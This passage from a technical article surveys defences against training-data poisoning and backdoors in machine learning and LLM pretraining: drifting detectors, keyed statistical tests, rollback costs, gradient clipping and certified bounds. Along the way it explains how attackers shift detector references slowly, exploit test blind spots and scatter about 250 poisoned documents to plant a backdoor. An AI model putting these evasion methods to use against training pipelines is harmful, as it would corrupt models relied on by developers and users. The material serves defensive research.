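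With clean traffic mixed in, the formula predicted that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of all requests. Simulations closely matched both ends of that range. In the easiest case, poisoning failed at 4.5% of traffic and succeeded at 6%, and in the hardest, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. On a busy site, even 6% of traffic could be expensive to generate.

The required shares are this low because the malicious requests were already close to normal, lying outside the accepted region by only 6% to 18% of its radius. An attacker whose poison stands out more would need a much larger share.

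The formula implies little risk for a pretraining monitor with one reference for the whole corpus. An attacker who controls 250 documents out of 260 million can move that reference by about a millionth of its radius. The danger is greater when each web domain or supplier has its own reference. Someone who writes half of the new documents from one domain could eventually move that domain's centroid by a full radius. A small spam filter that learns from user votes could be exposed in the same way.

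### Keeping a clean reference fixed

An attacker can't shift a reference that never changes, so the operator can store a checked set of examples or score new data with a model that has stopped training. Falling loss and the learning-rate schedule don't affect the frozen model's scores, because it always gives the same document the same score. Scoring this way requires an extra forward pass for every document, as does the comparison with earlier checkpoints.

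The disadvantage is that the reference becomes outdated. In the one-number example, with clean values that have a standard deviation of 3, the detector at first wrongly flags about one clean value in 1,160. If the clean data shift by 5 and the centroid stays at 0, it wrongly flags about one in 21. It also misses unusual values on the other side, such as −9, which still passes although it is now 14 from the clean average instead of 9.

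Replacing the reference periodically solves this only if someone checks the new data first. Trait-space monitoring also needed recalibration for each new model, and FedMAST's history could become outdated during a long attack.

### Admitting new data after a delay

Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before using them to update the detector. The operator can then estimate the false-positive rate from a large sample and discard the stored data if the rate is too high. This works well against a sudden attack that becomes obvious within a day.

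The delay doesn't stop a slow attacker, because poisoned points that raise no suspicion still enter the reference a day later and move it as before. It also makes the detector compare clean data with the previous day's reference. If 1,000 values arrive per day and clean data suddenly shift by 5, the detector in the example wrongly flags about 48 values on the first day. Without the delay, a window of 100 would adapt after about two extra false flags. If the model's training also waits for the stored data, as a spam filter's might, its users get a model that is a day out of date.

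### Hiding the test from the attacker

The attack on the centroid works best when the attacker knows where the edge is, but keeping the edge secret only slows the attack. An attacker who has to guess and stays at half the accepted distance to be safe needs 400 points instead of 200 to move the centroid to 20.

An attacker can exploit a blind spot in a statistical test. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two samples by ranking all their values together. One sample was a million values drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and the other was a million false values, each either −15 or 15. Although the samples were very different, the test gave a p-value of 0.99, meaning no sign of a difference. Half of the false values ranked below nearly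 all the normal values and half ranked above, so the average rank of the two samples was about the same.

The remedy is to transform both samples with a secret random polynomial before the test. Squaring, for example, turns both −15 and 15 into 225, far above nearly all the squared normal values, so the test easily detects them. Cubing leaves the false values at opposite extremes, so the test still fails. Cheng and colleagues therefore used nine random polynomials and combined the p-values. In 1,000 simulations for each of four attacks, with 50 values per sample, the combined p-values for poisoned data stayed close to zero. The method did not seem to affect honest data much.

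Running nine tests on short lists of numbers takes almost no computation. Setting the false-alarm rate needs more care, because the nine tests use the same data and the usual way of combining p-values assumes independent tests. Cheng and colleagues used only synthetic normal data, and their method requires a reference sample known to be safe. If clean data drift away from that sample, keyed tests will reject them just as ordinary tests do.

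Cheng and colleagues also warn about attackers who can alternate between submitting data and querying the model. These attackers can learn which samples passed the detector by checking whether the model's behaviour has changed. In continual learning, many users can do this.

### Comparing windows of different lengths

When the data change, the average over a short window shifts faster than the average over a long one, so a gap opens between them. Some drift detectors already use a similar comparison. For example, ADWIN, which Korycki and Krawczyk review, compares the average of an older part of the stream with that of a newer part.

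Suppose the detector in the example keeps a second centroid with a window of 10,000 and raises an alarm when the two centroids differ by more than 2. An attacker who moves the short-window centroid by 0.1 per point triggers the alarm after about 20 points. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to move it slowly enough for the long-window centroid to keep up, at roughly 0.0002 per point. Moving the centroid by 20 then takes about 100,000 points instead of 200.

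A sudden real shift of 5 also causes an alarm after about 50 points, and the gap doesn't show whether an attack caused it. A higher alarm limit would reduce these false alarms but let an attacker move faster. Longer windows make slow attacks harder, but the gap then takes longer to close after a real change.

Kloft and Laskov discuss a related defence that filters new data through several models trained on different past periods. An attacker who knows these models can look for examples that all of them accept and use those to poison the next model. SafeguardSGD is less exposed to this problem because its two windows track the total of each worker's gradients instead of judging gradients one at a time.

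## Acting on an alarm, and limiting harm without one

An alarm limits the damage only if the operator responds to it, and every response has a downside when the alarm is false. The pretraining run described earlier has 130,000 steps of 2,000 documents each. If a step takes 10 seconds and costs $1, the whole run takes about 15 days and costs $130,000.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Poison that remains after a true alarm |
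|---|---|---|
| Skip the batch | $1 and 2,000 clean documents | Everything learned before the alarm |
| Cut a document's weight to 0.1 | 90% of one clean document's effect | The same, plus a tenth of the new poison's effect |
| Quarantine a document | A delay in using one clean document | Everything learned before the alarm |
| Pause four hours for review | $1,440 of idle hardware | Everything learned before the alarm |
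| Go back 6,500 steps and train again | $6,500 | Anything learned before the restored checkpoint |

### Skipping, quarantine and review

Skipping a batch does so little harm that an operator can tolerate many false alarms. Even one every 100 steps would affect only 1% of the data, and the program could return those documents to the queue. Open-1B's rule, for example, skipped five updates after a very large gradient norm. But a detector may flag some kinds of clean data, such as text in rare languages, more than others, and the model would then learn less about them. An attacker who knows what sets off the detector could also put one strange document in each batch, making the program discard the 1,999 clean ones with it.

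If the detector scores single documents, the program can reduce a suspicious document's weight instead. In the earlier linear regression example, the gradients were −1, −4, −9 and, for the poisoned example, +14, which average to zero. Giving the poisoned example a weight of 0.1 changes the average to −3.15, and θ moves from 1 to about 1.32. Removing the example would have moved θ to 1.47. An attacker can make up for the lower weight by planting more documents.

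Quarantine keeps a document out of training until a person or a slower test has examined it. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would again flag too many documents to read. But if the detector also caught all 250 poisoned documents, poison would be about 1,000 times more concentrated in quarantine than in the corpus, and offline methods could search this smaller set while training continues. Poison would make up only 0.1% of the quarantined documents, so it would still be hard to find with spectral signatures, but a search for unusual strings that recur across documents might well find a shared trigger.

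During a review, it is usually better to keep training than to leave the hardware idle. The operator can keep the extra steps if the alarm is false, or discard them if it is genuine and be no further behind than if training had paused. When a model learns while serving users, however, further training could expose users to a poisoned model. The operator can serve an older version during the review, so a false alarm only leaves users with a slightly outdated model.

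### Rolling back to a checkpoint

Only returning to an earlier checkpoint removes what the model has learned from the poison. Suppose a data supplier's poisoned documents first reach the model at step 40,500 and then arrive once every 50 steps. The program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the detector raises an alarm at step 46,500. By then the model has trained on about 120 poisoned documents, roughly the number at which the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest models began to work.

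The latest clean checkpoint is from step 40,000. Returning to it and repeating the 6,500 steps without the supplier's data takes 18 hours and costs $6,500, or 5% of the budget for the run. With a detection delay of τ steps, K steps between checkpoints and a cost of c per step, the average cost is

$$\text{cost} \approx c\,\Big(\tau + \frac{K}{2}\Big)$$

because poisoning starts, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would reduce the average cost by only $450, so a faster detector would save much more than frequent checkpoints. Ten false alarms that each sent the run back 6,500 steps would cost half the budget.

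The operator knows when the alarm occurred but has to estimate when the poisoning began. The table shows what happens with different estimates.

| Estimated start of poisoning | Checkpoint restored | Cost of repeating the steps | Poisoned documents still in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 46,500, when the alarm occurred | 46,000 | $500 | 110 |
| Step 43,200 | 43,000 | $3,500 | 50 |
| Step 40,500, the true start | 40,000 | $6,500 | 0 |
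| Step 30,500 | 30,000 | $16,500 | 0 |

Restoring the most recent checkpoint would leave almost all the poison in place, and the attacker would need only a few more documents. Estimating that the poisoning began earlier than it did wastes money but does no other harm.

A CUSUM chart gives an estimate of when the poisoning began without extra computation. The estimate is the last step at which the chart's running total was zero. For a steady shift of half a standard deviation, it is typically off by tens of steps. If the poisoning builds up slowly, the total may return to zero many times after the attack begins, and the estimate will be too late. Testing old checkpoints for the backdoor also gives a late date. In this example, the backdoor would first appear around step 45,500, after 100 poisoned documents, although the poisoning began 5,000 steps earlier. A poisoned document is better evidence,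 because the operator can look up its source and find when the model first trained on data from there.

The clean checkpoint must also still be in storage. If the program keeps only the latest five checkpoints, the oldest is from step 42,000, when the model had already trained on 30 poisoned documents. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a checkpoint with Adam's running averages takes about 156 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping all 130 checkpoints would take about 20 terabytes, which is modest for a developer of such a model.

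Rollback helps little when an attacker has scattered poison through the whole corpus, because only the very first checkpoints are clean. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called SISA, which researchers developed for deleting personal data from models. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Removing a document then requires retraining only the model that used it. However, dividing the data can make the models less accurate, and 250 scattered documents would probably affect every part.

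### Gradient shaping

Some defences limit how much any single example can change the model, so they don't need an alarm. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be larger than those of clean ones and point in different directions. Gradient shaping means reducing both differences before each update.

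They tested this idea with DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect privacy. It shortens every per-example gradient g_i to a maximum length C and then adds random noise to the total:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Each entry of the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier. In the linear regression example, a limit of 4 changes the gradients to −1, −4, −4 and +4. Without noise, their average is −1.25, so θ moves from 1 to 1.125 instead of staying at 1. ZClip, by contrast, clips only the batch gradient.

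Clipping worked moderately well against random label flipping. In a test where a logistic regression model learned to tell dresses from coats in Fashion-MNIST, with poison equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Adding noise gave no further benefit. Clipping either made no difference or made things slightly worse against a stronger attack, which used 4,320 poisoned examples copied from only three points. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but thousands of identical gradients still add up. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a simple check for duplicates would expose it.

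They also tested a clean-label attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen input. The attacker added the poison while the developer was retraining an existing model. Purchase-100 is a dataset of shopping records, which the model sorts into 100 types of customer. The last column gives the relative loss of accuracy caused by the defence.

| Poison | Model and data | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
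|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | None | 46.6% | None |
| One example | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | Clipping | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| One example | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | None | 50% | None |
| One example | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Clipping | 21% | 48% |
| One example | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Clipping and noise | 21.2% | 15% |
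| Several examples | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | Clipping | Over 94% | About 1% |
| Several examples | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | Clipping and noise | 7.1% | 75% |

Clipping alone did not stop an attacker who could use several examples, but it raised the average number needed from about 1 to 5.4. Enough noise stopped this attack too, but left the model almost useless. Hong and colleagues attribute this to keeping the amount of noise fixed throughout training. Clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so noise that was tolerable at first eventually overwhelms them. They suggest reducing the noise as gradients shrink but leave this to future work.

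They did not test gradient shaping against backdoors. In a separate measurement, they put a small white square on 1% of the training images, all with the same label. The gradients of these images were at first much larger than those of clean images, but the difference faded as the model learned the pattern. Clipping would therefore restrict a backdoor mainly when the model starts to learn it, and would not affect poisoned documents whose gradients are of ordinary size.

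### Robust averages over single examples

Another option is to replace the average gradient with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the per-example gradients is smallest. As long as most examples are clean, an attacker can't move either the geometric median or the average of clipped gradients arbitrarily far in one step. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that neither rule is enough to stop an attacker from controlling the model.

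The theorem is about linear and logistic regression with D parameters, trained on H honest and P poisoned examples. It applies when

$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

For any model the attacker wants, there is then almost certainly a set of P poisoned examples that makes the robust gradient zero at that model. If training reaches that model, it stays there.

In these two kinds of regression, most of the honest examples' pull away from a wrong model cancels out. Each example's gradient lies along its own feature vector, and random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. For example, 100 vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to a vector of length about 10. Hoang shows that when every honest gradient is scaled to length 1, the expected pull per example is at most 12/√D. With some allowance for chance, the total pull is about 13H/√D. The P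 poisoned examples can offset a pull of up to P, which gives the condition above.

The attack on the geometric median is simple to carry out. The attacker draws features from the same distribution as the honest data and gives each example the label the attacker's desired model would predict. At that model's parameters, the poisoned gradients are all exactly zero, and together they keep the geometric median at zero. A filter that examines only the features would not detect anything unusual.

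With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, the condition requires about 1.7 million parameters, which is small by current standards. But the theorem also assumes that honest features are spread evenly in all directions and that H is at least 6,272 D ln D, which is about 150 billion examples here. A variant for models with more parameters relative to the data drops the requirement on H but needs a minimum amount of poison. For 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the main condition would require about 180 trillion parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how so few documents can plant a backdoor, which is a much narrower aim than choosing the whole model. It also doesn't prove that training would reach the attacker's model from a normal starting point.

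Still, the theorem covers the clipping that Hong and colleagues used, whatever the limit on gradient size, as long as there is no noise. Hoang also argues that flipping labels is about √D times less harmful than choosing both the features and the labels. The good result for clipping against random label flipping is therefore weak evidence of security. Hoang proposes training with fewer features, which gives the attacker fewer directions to exploit but limits what the model can learn.

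### Proving a limit on the damage

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a result by more than a stated amount. Abstract Gradient Training, a method by Sosnin and colleagues, provides certificates by keeping lower and upper bounds on each parameter that cover every model training could produce. At each step, it finds the lowest and highest gradients that each example could have for any parameters within these bounds. It then assumes that the attacker replaces the n examples in the batch that would make the most difference.

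A replacement example could have an unlimited gradient, so the method requires training to clip every gradient entry to between −κ and κ. With b examples in the batch and g_i^U for the highest possible gradient of example i, the upper limit on the average gradient is

$$\bar{g}^{\,U} = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } g_i^{U} + n\kappa\Big)$$

and the lower limit follows in the same way. Suppose θ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, κ is 10, and a batch has four clean examples with gradients of −1, −4, −9 and −4. Without poison, θ would move to 1.45. If the attacker can replace one example, the average gradient lies between −6.75 and 0.25, so θ ends up between 0.975 and 1.675. After a second step on the same batch, the method gives a range of 0.80 to 2.36, although the attacker could really reach only values between 0.96 and 2.06. The method overestimates because it combines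 the worst gradients for different values of θ, which can't all occur in one run.

After training, the developer can check whether every model within the final limits gives the same answer to a particular input. If so, no permitted attack could have changed that answer. The guarantee assumes the attacker can't affect the order of the data, the starting parameters or settings such as the learning rate. Sosnin and colleagues report that the calculation usually adds less than twice the normal training time.

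The limits in this version can only widen as training continues, so useful certificates often require large batches or few passes over the data. Certificates are also looser for classification with many classes, and a language model in effect chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. In the pretraining example, allowing one replaced document per batch would make the range for each parameter at least 130ηκ wide by the end, which is probably too wide to guarantee anything. Here η is the learning rate, and ηκ is the most that one clipped update can move a parameter. That allowance would also cover an attacker with 130,000 documents instead of 250. Sosnin and colleagues describe tighter calculations based on mixed-integer programming, but these quickly become too slow for large models.

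### An attacker who reacts to the learner

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies models that never stop learning. Each new example comes from the attacker with probability ε and from the clean data otherwise. The attacker sees all the parameters so far before choosing an example, which must lie within a permitted region, and tries to maximize the model's average loss over a very long run.

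The certificate uses a function λ of the parameters, which the defender can choose freely. If θ′ denotes the parameters after the next update and z the attacker's example, then

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

Over a long run, the increases and decreases in λ cancel out, so adding the expected change in λ to the loss at each step doesn't change the average. The average loss therefore can't exceed the largest possible value of the loss plus the expected change in λ. A well-chosen λ makes this limit small.

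Suppose a program estimates the average of a stream of numbers with a learning rate of 0.01. The clean numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and 5% of the stream comes from an attacker who can send any number between −10 and 10. With λ(θ) = 100θ², we can prove that the average squared error can't exceed about 0.31. An attacker who always sends 10 causes an error of about 0.28, so the limit is close to what an attack can achieve. Without an attacker, the error is about 0.005.

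Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for estimating averages in 20 dimensions and for linear classifiers with 30 features and a constant term. The classifiers distinguished between pairs of image classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using features from a pretrained network. With 1% to 5% of the stream poisoned, the loss always stayed below the certified limit under the three kinds of attack they tried. They also used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small.

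Another experiment applied the method to reward learning, in which a model learns from human ratings which answers people prefer. Developers use these reward models to train chatbots, so users who submit dishonest ratings could influence a chatbot's behaviour. The experiment used HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. BERT, a pretrained language model, converted each prompt and answer to a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30 features. A linear model then learned to predict the ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Poorly chosen settings left the linear model open to attack, but they also produced worse certificates, so a developer could have rejected them in advance.

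This reward model had only 31 adjustable parameters, and the experiment did not train a chatbot on its scores. The certificate also assumes that the clean data do not drift. Because it limits a long-run average, it does not rule out a brief collapse like the one that accumulative poisoning causes. At present, these certificates are useful for small linear models, which could include a spam filter or the last layer of a larger system, when a few per cent of the data are poisoned. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

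### Combining detection with limits on influence

Detection works best against concentrated poison, where limits on influence fail. If every example in a batch is poisoned, clipping each gradient or using the geometric median still leaves an update in the attacker's direction, but a detector might recognise the batch immediately. Limits work better against an attacker who relies on a few examples with very large gradients, because they reduce the harm from the first such example, before any alarm is possible. Tight clipping also protected models against accumulative poisoning.

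Neither approach reliably handles a backdoor scattered through a pretraining corpus. It leaves too little evidence for current detectors, and 250 ordinary-sized gradients can pass through clipping unchanged. A certificate for accuracy on clean inputs could remain valid while the backdoor works. To certify that there is no backdoor, the developer would have to specify the triggered inputs, which normally only the attacker knows.

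Where both approaches work, each can make the other more effective. An outlier filter narrows the range of examples an attacker can use, which tightens the certificate. In the averaging example, halving the attacker's range to between −5 and 5 lowers the limit on the error from 0.31 to 0.08. The certificate also depends on the assumed share of poison, and the limit rises to about 1.1 if that share is 10% instead of 5%. A detector could therefore monitor whether the share has risen above 5%, which is much easier than finding every poisoned example.

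Clipping can also give a detector more time. In Hong and colleagues' tests, a targeted attack needed about five times as many poisoned examples when clipping was used. If clipping had a similar effect on a backdoor, the detector would see about five times as many poisoned examples before the attack succeeded. An operator could then quarantine single documents on weak evidence, since wrongly removing one does little harm, and roll back only when evidence from many documents points to the same source and starting date.
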